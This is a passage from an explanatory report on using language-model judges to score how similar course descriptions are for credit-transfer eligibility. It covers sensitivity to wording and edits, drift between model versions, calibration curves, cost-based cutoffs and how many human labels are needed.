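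The 2.5% for prompts also reflects more than sensitivity to wording, because the longer prompts added examples and rules. Some of the switches are probably ordinary variation between runs, since changing the reasoning effort produced nearly as many, and that effect was not statistically significant.

Still, the overall rate is far below GPT-4's 14% on the simpler insurance questions. The newer models and their reasoning probably explain part of the difference. The task also helped lower the rate, because each item had a correct answer, while the meaning of an insurance term can be disputed. Course descriptions seem likely to fall between the two.

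Prompts with similar accuracy can produce different proportions of false accepts and false rejects. The 60 designs averaged 96.5% accuracy, and the level of detail in the prompt changed accuracy by only 0.4 points on average. But 81% of the errors with the shortest prompt were false accepts, compared with 52% with the longest. If each prompt made 21 errors on the 600 items, the shortest would wrongly accept 17 answers and wrongly reject four, while the longest would wrongly accept 11 and wrongly reject ten. A university should count false accepts and false rejects separately for each version of its question.

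Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the models rate sentences from 1 to 7. Changing how detailed the prompt was moved the average rating by 0.05 points for sentiment and 0.15 for toxicity, or about 1 and 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. A shift of that size in similarity scores would change eligibility mainly for pairs already close to the cutoff.

### Pairs of cases, clauses and statutes

Few studies have directly tested language models as judges of how similar legal texts are. None appears to take pairs of cases, clauses or statutes near a cutoff, report how often lawyers agree about them, and then reword the question. The insurance study has human answers and carefully reworded questions, but it asks about one policy at a time. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compare pairs of answers, but their labels come partly from the model judges themselves.

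The relevance data come closest to having a cutoff, because Arabzadeh and Clarke counted passages with grades of 2 or 3 as relevant and 0 or 1 as irrelevant. For GPT-4o, they sampled up to ten passages at each grade for every query, so the sample includes many clear cases. Recounting the verdicts for only the passages graded 1 or 2 could give a rough idea of what happens near the cutoff, but these passages are search results rather than legal texts.

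As with courses, a legal test would have to state what kind of similarity matters. Two court cases can have nearly identical facts but raise different legal questions. Two lease clauses can differ only in whether the tenant "may" or "must" renew, which makes them very similar as texts but different in legal effect.

A useful first study could be fairly small, with perhaps 100 pairs of clauses that score near a proposed cutoff. At least three lawyers would label each pair independently, and the judge would answer five versions of one question about legal effect for each pair. The judge should also answer one version five times, to show how much its verdicts vary without rewording. With 100 pairs, a 14% rate of disagreement between two versions would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. That would be precise enough to distinguish a judge that rarely changes its verdict from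 one that often does, but not to compare two good judges.

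## Changing the documents or the model

In a controlled-change test, staff keep the question the same and change a document. They copy a course description, alter one sentence in a known way, and have the judge compare the copy with the original. The score should fall if they insert "not" into the sentence that promises laboratory work, but it should barely move if they only reword that sentence. Like the repeat test, this test needs no human ratings.

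The test needs both harmless edits and edits that should change the verdict, because a judge that gives every pair 90 would pass with only the first kind, and a judge that changes its verdict after any edit would pass with only the second. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the two abilities separately in seven judges that decided whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, which is a different task from similarity scoring. People determined which edits changed the correct verdict. At settings where the judges kept their verdict after about 95% of the harmless edits, they changed it after only 32% of the edits that should have changed it. They were better at noticing when an edit made a claim cover more situations ("in all basins" instead of "in this basin") than when it made the claim more certain. In a course description, dropping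 "may" from "may include laboratory work" would make the claim more certain.

### One altered sentence in a Wikipedia passage

Aksoy and colleagues applied the test to similarity scores. In their main experiment, they gave the standard prompt, which has four scoring bands, to seven models: GPT-4o, three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4.

A program altered a sentence from a Wikipedia article by negating it ("Caesar was not a Roman general"), swapping "and" and "or", or changing a name or date. It then put the original and altered versions in separate but otherwise identical documents, with zero to nine sentences before and zero to nine after, which gives 100 positions in documents of 1 to 19 sentences. The surrounding sentences came either from the same article or from an unrelated one. The 100 positions, three kinds of change, two kinds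 of surroundings and seven models made 4,200 settings, each with at least 100 pairs of documents.

All seven models penalised negation most and the "and"/"or" swap least, with replaced names in between. But the sizes of the penalties differed greatly.

| Model | Average score of a single sentence against its negation | How much higher "and"/"or" swaps scored than negations, in original surroundings | Extra penalty when the change comes early |
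|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 | 37 points | Up to 5 or 6 points |
| Gemma 4 | 18 | 15 points | Up to 5 or 6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52 | 5 to 6 points | Little or none |

The other four models also showed little effect of position, and some penalised late changes slightly more than early ones. The effect can also vary within a single model. When the surrounding text was unrelated, GPT-4o's preference reversed for two of the three kinds of change. When a judge compares two answers, a user can swap their order to expose a bias, but the position of a difference within a document is usually fixed. Course outcomes are an exception because they usually form a list in no particular order, so a university can shuffle the list and see whether the score changes.

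Unrelated surrounding text raised the average score in almost every setting, and by 1 to 10 points for negated pairs. For two models, the lowest scores rose by more than the average. The 10th percentile for negated pairs rose by 30 points for Gemma and 15 for Claude Sonnet 5, while scores in the upper part of the range rose by 5 points or less.

Aksoy and colleagues had considered two explanations. Related text might raise the score by helping a judge dismiss the altered sentence as a slip, or lower it because the altered sentence contradicts the text around it. For example, the claim that Caesar was not a general conflicts with the rest of a passage about his campaigns. The results favour the second explanation. People, by contrast, sometimes overlook an alteration that fits the story around it, although the experiments that found this did not show them two documents side by side.

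For a university, the same missing requirement may therefore lower one course's score more than another's. For example, a sentence that rules out laboratory work will probably lower the score more in a description that mentions experiments throughout than in one that never mentions them again.

The experiment also contains a small repeat test. Single-sentence documents have no surrounding text, so the models scored some identical pairs twice. Depending on the model, the two scores matched exactly for 19% to 70% of these pairs and differed by 2.5 to 10.8 points on average. Two scores from the judge in the earlier examples, which had a standard deviation of 4, would differ by about 4.5 points on average. At least one of the seven models is much noisier than that on short texts at its default settings.

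### A cutoff of 90 under two OpenAI models

The result closest to an eligibility decision comes from pairs of documents, 15 to 19 sentences long, with one sentence negated. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of these pairs at 90 or above, which would make them eligible under a cutoff of 90, while GPT-4o scored only 16% that high. Both models come from OpenAI and received the same prompt and nearly the same documents.

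The same written rule would mean different things under the two models. Under GPT-5.6 Sol, a pair passes if most of the text matches. Under GPT-4o, a single contradiction usually makes a pair fail, though about one in six such pairs still passes.

Length explains much of GPT-5.6 Sol's result. If a crude judge scored documents by the percentage of sentences that match, one changed sentence would leave a score of 0 for a one-sentence document, 80 for five sentences, 90 for ten and about 95 for nineteen. With a cutoff of 90, every document of ten or more sentences would pass with one sentence changed, whatever that sentence said. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores rise in a similar way, from an average of 52 for a single negated sentence to 90 or more for nearly every long document.

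This isn't necessarily a mistake by the model, since two texts that agree in 18 of 19 sentences arguably belong in the prompt's top band. It becomes a problem when an institution uses the score to decide something that depends on the one sentence that differs. GPT-4o's figure also depends partly on the cutoff of 90. Its scores cluster at the edges of the bands, so a cutoff of 75 would probably admit many more of the same pairs.

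A small change to a contract can be decisive. Suppose a buyer may cancel an order if the delivery is late and the goods are damaged. If each problem affects 10% of orders, independently of the other, the buyer can cancel 1% of orders. If the clause says "or" instead, the buyer can cancel 19%. The rest of the contract may be identical, and all seven models penalised this kind of change least. Aksoy and colleagues point to *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* (2017), in which a missing comma left the meaning of a list unclear and led to a multi-million-dollar settlement.

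A judge can avoid much of this dilution by comparing the documents clause by clause, or requirement by requirement as with the checklists described earlier. If 18 clauses score 100 and one scores 20, the average is 96, but the lowest score is 20. A rule based on the lowest score catches the change however long the document is. This rule is also more sensitive to noise, because the lowest of many scores is the most likely to be low by chance, so a person should read that clause before the university refuses anyone.

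Another option is to ask the model to find the discrepancy directly. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) gives models contracts with deliberately introduced contradictions and asks whether a contract contains one, where it is and which law it violates. A legal expert helped check these edits. They test detection rather than similarity scoring, but they are closer to what a legal institution needs than edits to Wikipedia.

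Aksoy and colleagues did not collect human scores, so their experiment can't establish which model is right. An "and"/"or" swap in an encyclopedia article often changes very little ("poems and plays" against "poems or plays"), so a high score may be correct. All the texts are in English, and a program made every edit with no check on whether it mattered. Every negation was an inserted "not", so the scores may reflect the word more than the reversed meaning.

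A university can check that last possibility by adding a "not" without changing the meaning, such as by changing "laboratory work is optional" to "laboratory work is not compulsory". If the score falls as far as it does for a real reversal, the judge is responding to the word "not". Twenty or thirty course descriptions, each with one decisive edit and one harmless edit, would make a useful first test. Staff should write the edits because they know which sentences decide whether a student gets credit.

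### New versions of the same judge

GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol are almost two years apart, but several studies from 2026 suggest that even moving from one version to the next can cause problems a university might not expect. None of these studies measured similarity scores.

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and rate them from 1 to 4, where 3 and 4 favour acceptance. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, favoured accepting 82% of the papers in the main sample. The next three versions favoured 46%, 54% and 17%, and Opus 5.5, released in September, favoured 12%. Human reviewers favoured acceptance in 31% of their reviews of the same papers. The main sample had only 24 papers, but the share also fell by 52 percentage points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 on 183 randomly drawn papers. It fell by 53 points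 between two versions of Gemini on 60 papers. Running the same version again changed whether it favoured acceptance for at most five papers.

Telling the models that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions did not help. Opus 4.6 then favoured 92% of the papers, and Opus 5.5 still favoured 12%.

The swings were so large partly because the models used very little of the scale. All but two of their 475 reviews in the main sample gave a 2 or a 3, so a moderate change in severity could move many papers across the boundary between those two scores. The newer version, Opus 5.5, also found more to criticise. Its rewritten critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. A third model checked a sample of the weaknesses against the papers and found that the text supported more than 80% of those from each version. A similarity judge that notices more real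 differences between two courses would likewise give lower scores, so the old cutoff would be wrong for it even if it were the better judge.

Newer versions are sometimes more lenient, however. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays. Three of the newer models were stricter and two were more lenient, and average scores changed by 19 to 133 points out of 1,000. The largest change was a drop when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5. A school that made this switch between one year group and the next would have seen scores fall by that much even if the students wrote equally well.

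Some institutions try to avoid the problem by using ranks. *HistoRAG* (2026) describes several models that scored historical documents for relevance. Their scores correlated above 0.96, yet keeping every document that scored 7 or more would have produced very different collections depending on the model. The paper recommends percentiles instead of fixed scores. Percentiles work for choosing what to read first, but they suit eligibility badly because, if the top 30% of applications get credit, a student's result depends on who else applied that year.

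Ranks can also change with the model version. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score research proposals. Switching to the newer version replaced between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. This was 12 to 35 percentage points more than the turnover from noise between two runs of the same version.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no reliable difference in accuracy between successive releases of the MiniMax models. But in most of its tests the judge chose the better of two answers, and a judge that becomes equally harsher towards both will still choose the same one. With a cutoff, the same change could move a score across the threshold and alter eligibility.

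### What pinning holds fixed

The university should first pin the model version by requesting a specific dated model instead of a general name, which the provider can redirect to a newer model. It should also store the exact prompt, the settings and the program that reads the model's answers.

Pinning a hosted model works only while the provider keeps it running. On 14 January 2027, OpenAI will shut down the version of GPT-4o that Aksoy and colleagues tested, having given three months' notice. Microsoft retires OpenAI's models on its own schedule, so the same model can have a different end date there, and requests to a retired version return errors. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 midway through the study, after the provider classed the model as legacy.

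A model can also change while its name stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared one model's answers in June and August, using the same identifier and low reasoning setting. The model reasoned before 59% of its answers in June and before none in August. One measure of bias halved while a related one stayed exactly the same, so a single average might have hidden the change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) concludes that auditors cannot tell from an old test result alone that it no longer describes the model in use.

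An institution that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep the same model file indefinitely. This is an advantage for a rule that has to stay the same for years, and it may justify choosing a somewhat weaker model. Institutions that use a model hosted by someone else need a way to detect changes to it.

### Rescoring a fixed set

The university can detect a change in the judge by rescoring the fixed set of course pairs suggested earlier. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) explains why this works. If the average score of real applications falls, either the judge has become harsher or the applications have become worse. The fixed pairs never change, so if their scores move by more than the usual noise, the judge has changed. If the pairs have reference labels, the university can also use them for recalibration.

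The set has to be large enough to detect the smallest change that matters. Sunkavalli calculated that 20 essays would usually reveal four of the five version changes, but that the smallest, 19 points out of 1,000, would take about 100. If a similarity judge's single scores have a standard deviation of 4, the difference between an old and a new score has a standard deviation of about 5.7. Twenty pairs then give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of about 4 points, and about 65 pairs give the same chance of detecting a shift of 2 points. These are minimums, because two versions also score particular pairs differently, which adds variation. A shift of 2 points is worth detecting if most applications score near the cutoff. In a pool spread evenly from 70 to 90, it changes the share that pass by about ten percentage points.

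Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If a university tests for a change every month and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in a year is about 46% when the tests are independent. In Li's simulations, a common method that tests again after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li proposes a statistical test that allows for continuous checking. A university that checks only twelve times a year has a simpler option, which is to require stronger evidence by accepting a false-alarm chance of only about 0.4% per check.

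When the university has to move to a new version, it should score the fixed set with both versions while the old one still works. A simple first measure is the share of cases whose outcome differs between the two versions, which *RADE* (2026) recommends for updates in general. As in the rewording test, the university should subtract from that share the share that differs between two runs of the old version.

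The direction of the changes is just as informative. Suppose 40 verdicts change. If 35 pairs go from eligible to ineligible and five go the other way, the new judge is mostly stricter, and a lower cutoff may restore most of the original verdicts. If 20 go each way, moving the cutoff will not help. Zhang and Yang distinguish three outcomes that call for different responses.

| What the fixed set shows | Why it matters | Response |
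|---|---|---|
| Most pairs now get the same score | The judge no longer separates good cases from bad ones | Do not use the new version |
| Pairs change places more than they do between runs of one version | No conversion of old scores into new ones can restore the order | Keep the old version, or score the cases again with the new one |
| Scores shift but the order holds | The cutoff is in the wrong place | Recalibrate |

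The first outcome happened with one of their three open-weight models. After an update, Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score. As in the Thai bar-exam study, the model's written explanations gave no sign of the problem. As for the second outcome, suppose two pairs of courses both scored 80 with the old version and score 72 and 88 with the new one. No table that converts an old 80 into a new score can be right for both pairs.

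Recalibration, which the next section explains, can work well in the third case. In Sunkavalli's data, adjusting each version to 100 human-scored essays nearly eliminated the spurious 133-point decline on average, though a single adjustment could still be off by about 13 points either way.

The fixed set can understate a change if it doesn't resemble the real cases. Zhang and Yang compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 on 48 test proposals, half of them chosen because they were clearly sound or clearly flawed, and 12.5% of the verdicts differed. On a larger and more ordinary set, 33% differed. Adjusting the scores using the 48 proposals reduced the figure for the larger set to 19%. The university should therefore also run both versions on a fresh sample of recent applications and have staff label the pairs on which the verdicts differ, since some of the changes may be improvements.

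The repeat test described earlier also has to be redone for each new version. *Pinned and Still Unstable* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between identical runs on one benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. A review band wide enough for the old judge may be too narrow for its replacement.

Finally, the university should time the switch to fall between application rounds. If it switches during a round, two students with the same course can get different verdicts because one applied a week later.

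## Calibrating the scores and placing the cutoff

After a university has chosen a judge, written its prompt and pinned its version, it still has to decide which scores earn credit. A raw score of 80 doesn't show how likely staff would be to approve the course, so a cutoff of 80 could be strict or lenient. Calibration uses pairs of courses that staff have already labelled to estimate the chance of approval at each score.

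### One cutoff, 33 judges

Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, show that a raw score can be a poor guide to whether a response meets a cutoff. They used 4,501 AI-written responses to workplace tasks. A worker with experience in the occupation had rated each response from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant usable without edits. The ratings measure quality rather than similarity, but they have a fixed cutoff. The workers accepted 61.1% of the responses, while the model judges accepted from 3.0% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 97.9% (Llama 3.3 70B) across 33 combinations of model, prompt and settings.

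How well a judge ranked the responses was a poor guide to how many it would accept. Claude Opus 4.7 and a model trained further on the workers' ratings were almost equally good at ordering two responses as the worker did, yet their average scores were 4.4 points apart on the nine-point scale. Matching the workers' average score wasn't enough to get the acceptance rate right either. GPT-OSS-120B scored only 0.12 points above the workers on average, but its scores clustered near 7, and it accepted 78.4% of the responses.

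An institution that wants the right pass rate should choose the judge whose pass rate is most accurate. When Lyu and Thompson used half of the tasks to pick the judge that ranked items best, its pass rate on the other half was off by an average of 10.5 percentage points. The error fell to 5.8 points when they instead picked the judge with the most accurate pass rate. That is still large, and reducing it further requires converting scores to probabilities.

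### From scores to probabilities

The simplest way to convert the scores is to take pairs that staff have labelled, say 200 of them, group them by score, and count how many in each group are eligible.

| Score | Pairs | Eligible | Share eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–69 | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| 70–79 | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| 80–89 | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| 90–100 | 40 | 36 | 90% |

A graph of these shares against the scores is a calibration curve. In this example, a pair with a score in the 80s has about a 60% chance of being eligible. But the groups are crude, because a pair that scores 80 gets the same estimate as one that scores 89.

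Logistic regression replaces the steps with a smooth S-shaped curve. Software finds the two numbers, a midpoint and a steepness, that make the observed labels most probable. For the table above, with every score placed at the middle of its group, the curve for a score s is approximately

probability of eligible = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.141 × (s − 81.2)))

The chance of eligibility is 46% at a score of 80, 50% at 81.2, and 80% at about 91.

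If the judge had been ten points more lenient on every pair, the midpoint would have been 91.2 and every pair would have kept the same probability. Calibration therefore corrects a judge that is too harsh or too lenient by a constant amount, which averaging repeated runs cannot do. But it does not reduce the noise in the judge's scores, and it cannot correct the order of two pairs that the judge has ranked wrongly.

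Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of eligibility never falls as the score rises. Suppose three of five pairs that scored 80 are eligible, two of five that scored 82, and four of five that scored 85. The shares are 60%, 40% and 80%, so the first two are out of order. Isotonic regression merges those two groups, which gives 50% for scores of 80 and 82 and leaves 80% for a score of 85.

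This flexibility requires more data. According to *Probability calibration*, a guide from the software library scikit-learn, isotonic regression does at least as well as logistic regression with more than about 1,000 cases, but with fewer it tends to fit chance patterns in the sample. Logistic regression suits small samples, although it works best when the scores of eligible and ineligible cases each have a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread. Scores that cluster on a few numbers don't meet that condition. A university with a few hundred labels should probably use the logistic curve and compare it with the simple table to check whether the curve fits badly near the cutoff.

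*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression to correct three models that graded medical diagnoses more strictly than an expert panel did. The correction used 300 of the panel's scores for model-written diagnoses and 30 for ward diagnoses, and it removed the average gap between the models and the panel. But it raised every score while the maximum stayed at 5, so the scores ended up closer together. A cutoff applied after such a correction may be less able to separate good cases from very good ones.

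### Checking the curve on other cases

A curve fits the pairs used to fit it better than it will fit new ones, so the university has to check it on other labelled pairs. If it plans to accept pairs with at least an 80% chance of being eligible, the most informative pairs to check are those with a predicted chance between 70% and 90%. About 80% of them should turn out to be eligible. If only 60% are, the curve is too inaccurate near the cutoff to place it reliably, even if it fits well elsewhere.

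An average over all cases is a poor substitute for this check. Lyu and Thompson fitted curves for the probability that a worker would accept a response, and the estimated pass rate came within 0.1 percentage points of the true one. But they did equally well by ignoring the judge and giving every response the workers' overall pass rate as its probability. That constant is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help decide which responses to accept. The university should also check that pairs with higher calibrated probabilities really are eligible more often.

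The same experiment shows that the curve should predict the verdict rather than the average human score. When Lyu and Thompson converted each judge's scores into predicted worker scores and then applied the cutoff of 7, the pass rate was typically off by 10.7 percentage points. Predicted averages lie closer to the middle than individual ratings do. If half of the workers would rate a response 5 and half would rate it 8, the predicted score is 6.5, so the response fails even though half of the workers would accept it.

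*Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) proposes a different conversion that matches the whole distribution of the judge's scores to that of people's scores. For example, if 30% of the judge's scores exceed a given score, that score is converted to the one that 30% of the human scores exceed. This should bring the judge's pass rate close to the human pass rate, but the judge and the people may still pass different cases.

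A calibration curve also depends on the population it was fitted to. Suppose half of the labelled pairs are eligible, and the university starts admitting students from a partner college whose courses are eligible 80% of the time. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves how the probabilities should change if only the share of eligible pairs differs. The overall odds of eligibility rise from 1:1 to 4:1, so the odds for each pair also rise fourfold. A score that meant a 50% chance of eligibility now means an 80% chance.

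In practice, other things usually differ as well. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested eight small models on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summaries and code, and had them state the probability that an answer was correct. They fitted a logistic curve to adjust the probabilities on one task, then applied it to another. The borrowed curve made the probabilities worse in 34% of the 448 combinations. Correcting for the share of correct answers, which they estimated without new labels, made the probabilities worse in 49%.

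Sixteen labels from the new task helped more. Afrin and Shihab used them to fit a simpler curve, whose one adjustable number makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. This curve did harm in only 9% of the combinations. Part of the improvement came from the curve's simplicity, because the same kind of curve did harm in 13% when it was borrowed from another task. With the one stronger model they tried, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a borrowed logistic curve did harm on average, while one fitted to 16 local labels improved the probabilities and never made them worse. A university that calibrates its judge on computer science courses should therefore collect at least a few labels in law or chemistry before using the curve there.

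The sampling method also affects the curve. Labeling extra pairs near the cutoff, as advised earlier, does little damage because the curve estimates the chance of eligibility at each score separately. But if staff select pairs by their label, gathering 100 past approvals and 100 past refusals when most applications succeed, the curve will give probabilities that are too low for real applications, and the university will have to apply Elkan's correction.

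### Stated confidence and token probabilities

The curve can take the judge's confidence as input instead of a similarity score. A university could ask the judge to state how likely staff would be to approve the course. If the provider reveals token probabilities, the university could instead ask a yes-or-no question and read the model's probability for each answer. With 60% on "yes" and 20% on "no", the confidence in "yes" is 60/80, or 75%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

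Both look like probabilities, and if they are accurate, they can be used without labels. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the accuracy of stated confidence on 15 models from 2025 and early 2026. The models answered 200 multiple-choice questions and stated how sure they were of each answer. They were graded by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). An answer given with 80% confidence has a squared difference of 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

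Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% would give 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, did worst, at 0.367. Many of the questions were deliberately odd, such as what the fifth word of a chapter is, so we can infer little from the scores about how sure a model is when it compares two courses. Brier scores also depend on accuracy, not just calibration, a caveat given in scikit-learn's documentation. Still, the range is too wide to assume that an untested model is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence.

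*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared two measures of a judge's confidence on 490 pairs of chatbot answers. The judge either stated the probability that answer A was better than answer B or chose one of them, in which case its confidence was taken from the token probabilities. The stated probabilities were off by 12 percentage points on average and the token probabilities by 27. When the token probability of A was above 80%, it averaged 98%, but A was better only 61% of the time. Landesberg's explanation is that a token probability measures the model's confidence after it has already committed to an answer.

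The stated probabilities had a less visible problem in the middle of the range.

| Average stated probability that A is better | How often A was better |
|---|---|
| 17% | 12% |
| 29% | 41% |
| 43% | 53% |
| 69% | 46% |
| 88% | 76% |

When the judge stated a probability between 29% and 69%, that number carried almost no information about which answer was better. A calibration curve would correctly adjust the probabilities in all three middle groups to near 50%, but the university could not use it to decide which cases within those groups to accept.

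The closest evidence on similarity, from *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), shows the same pattern. A model and human raters each decided which of two stories was more like a third and gave their confidence from 1 to 5. When the model's confidence was 2 or 3, it agreed with people about half the time, no better than chance. Agreement was no better at 4, even when the people were fairly sure of their answers. At 5, which the model gave in most cases, it agreed with confident people 95% to 97% of the time. So on this task only a confidence of 5 was a useful sign of agreement, and it would have been a mistake to read a 4 as "fairly sure".

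Small models' stated confidence may be even less informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

Token probabilities are sometimes a better measure of confidence than the model's stated confidence, depending on the prompt used to read them. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each model's answers and stated confidence fixed and changed only that prompt. Stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 70% of the time. For token probabilities, the figure was 57% after the bare question and 76% after the prompt that had produced the answer. Across five models and four sets of questions, the better method changed with the prompt in eight of the 20 combinations. A university that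 uses token probabilities should therefore read them in the same prompt that produces the verdict. With many commercial models, it can't use them because the provider doesn't reveal them.

Either number can replace the similarity score in the calibration curve, and logistic regression can also combine two of them. The labels then show which input best separates eligible from ineligible pairs near the cutoff.

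### Choosing the costs

A calibrated probability is still not a decision. Suppose a pair has a 70% chance of being eligible. Whether to accept it depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let C_FA be the cost of a false accept and C_FR the cost of a false reject, each measured as how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one. If the chance of eligibility is p, then

- accepting the pair has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, because the pair is ineligible with probability 1 − p
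- rejecting it has an expected cost of p × C_FR

Accepting is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_FA is less than p × C_FR, which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR)

If a false accept is four times as bad as a false reject, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and the university should refuse the pair with a 70% chance of being eligible. Elkan sets out a more general form of this rule and gives the example of a bank that sensibly blocks a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. The harm can be non-financial. At a university, a false reject may mean that a student spends a term repeating a course, and a false accept may mean that a student starts organic chemistry without ever having worked in a laboratory.

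The logistic curve from the earlier example turns each threshold into a cutoff on the judge's own scale.

| Which mistake is worse | Threshold for the probability | Cutoff for the score |
|---|---|---|
| False reject, four times | 0.2 | About 71 |
| Neither | 0.5 | About 81 |
| False accept, four times | 0.8 | About 91 |

Different people should choose the threshold and fit the curve. The threshold depends on how much worse it is to admit an unprepared student than to make a prepared one repeat a course, which is a value judgment for the faculty or whoever else is accountable for the rule. The curve is a measurement that anyone with the labels can check. Keeping the two separate also makes changes easier. When a new model version uses the scale differently, the university refits the curve and keeps the threshold of 0.8. The faculty can also change the threshold without new labels if it decides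 that false rejects matter more than it had thought.

A cutoff of 80 on its own hides both parts. A cutoff fitted to maximise agreement with people, as in the insurance study, also hides them, because it treats the two mistakes as equally bad when nobody has decided that they are.

How bad each mistake is may also differ between courses. For a laboratory course that later courses depend on, a false accept might be nine times as bad as a false reject, which gives a threshold of 0.9 and a cutoff of about 97. For an elective, the two mistakes might be equally bad. Both cutoffs can come from the same calibration curve if it fits both kinds of course.

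The rule finds the cutoff with the lowest weighted error total for a given judge, but the result can still be bad. Suppose each false accept counts as much as four false rejects. On the 200 labelled pairs, a cutoff of 80 produces 28 false accepts and 22 false rejects, for a total of 4 × 28 + 22 = 134. A cutoff of 90 produces four false accepts and has a total of only 74, but it wrongly rejects 58 of the 94 eligible pairs. If a faculty finds this unacceptable, it has either given false accepts too much weight or needs a judge that separates the pairs better.

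A badly chosen curve can also make decisions worse than using no curve. In one test, Afrin and Shihab accepted an answer if its probability of being correct was at least 0.5, and counted a penalty of 0.5 for each answer they did not accept. A logistic curve fitted on other tasks pushed many probabilities below the threshold, so the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37% and the average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728. The university should therefore calculate the total penalty for its decisions on the held-out pairs, with and without the curve.

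### How many labels

If the judge matches the reference label on 80 of 100 pairs near the cutoff, the 95% confidence interval for its agreement rate runs from about 71% to 87%. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many labeled pairs.

| Labelled pairs near the cutoff | 95% interval if 80% agree |
|---|---|
| 25 | 61% to 91% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 76% to 84% |
| 1,000 | 77% to 82% |

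Estimating separate rates for the two kinds of mistake takes more labels, because each rate uses only some of the pairs. If 50 of the 100 pairs are ineligible and the judge accepts ten of them, the false-accept rate is 20%, with an interval from 11% to 33%. Even if the judge accepts none of the 50, the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

The intervals assume that the pairs are independent. If 20 of the 100 pairs involve the same statistics course, one misreading of that course can produce many errors, so the intervals will be too narrow. The university can allow for this by treating pairs that share a course as one group when it calculates the interval.

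Improving a calibration curve takes far fewer labels than proving that it is good enough. Afrin and Shihab could usually improve the probabilities with sixteen labels. Their formal test for detecting unacceptably wrong borrowed curves caught only 13% of them in simulations with 1,024 labels. With a small budget, it makes sense to use most of the labels to fit the curve and to acknowledge that the check is rough.

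A university could use 300 pairs near the likely cutoff, 200 to fit the curve and 100 to check it. If three people read each pair and each reading takes ten minutes, the work takes 150 hours. When readers disagree about a pair, the university can fit the curve to the share who would accept it instead of a single label.

### Why a perfect judge can look mediocre

Because labels are so expensive, an institution may prefer a statistic that can be calculated without them. Educational testing theory has several, which estimate an exam's reliability from a single sitting. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested three of them on a judge whose accuracy was known.

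Zhu wrote 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten statements that a full answer would contain, and built 210 short answers from random subsets of the statements. Distractors, sentences on the same topic that made a different claim, replaced 65% of the missing statements. Because of this construction, the correct verdict on every checklist item was known without human raters. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decided whether each answer contained each statement. It gave ten readable verdicts for 180 of the answers, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong.

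An answer passes if it contains enough of the ten statements. With a pass mark of six, the judge correctly passed or failed 90.0% of the 180 answers. Zhu calculated the three statistics from the judge's verdicts and again from the correct ones.

| At a pass mark of six | Judge's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 90.0% | 100% |
| KR-20 (does not depend on the pass mark) | 0.522 | 0.523 |
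| Dependability index | 0.516 | 0.541 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.759 | 0.750 |

Even when every verdict is correct, none of the statistics comes close to 1, and one of them is slightly higher for the judge's verdicts than for the correct ones. The calculations are right, but none of the statistics measures the judge's accuracy.

KR-20 is the version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items. It measures whether answers that contain one statement tend to contain the others too. With k items, where p is the share of answers that contain a given item,

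KR-20 = k/(k − 1) × (1 − (sum of p(1 − p) over the items) / (variance of the total scores))

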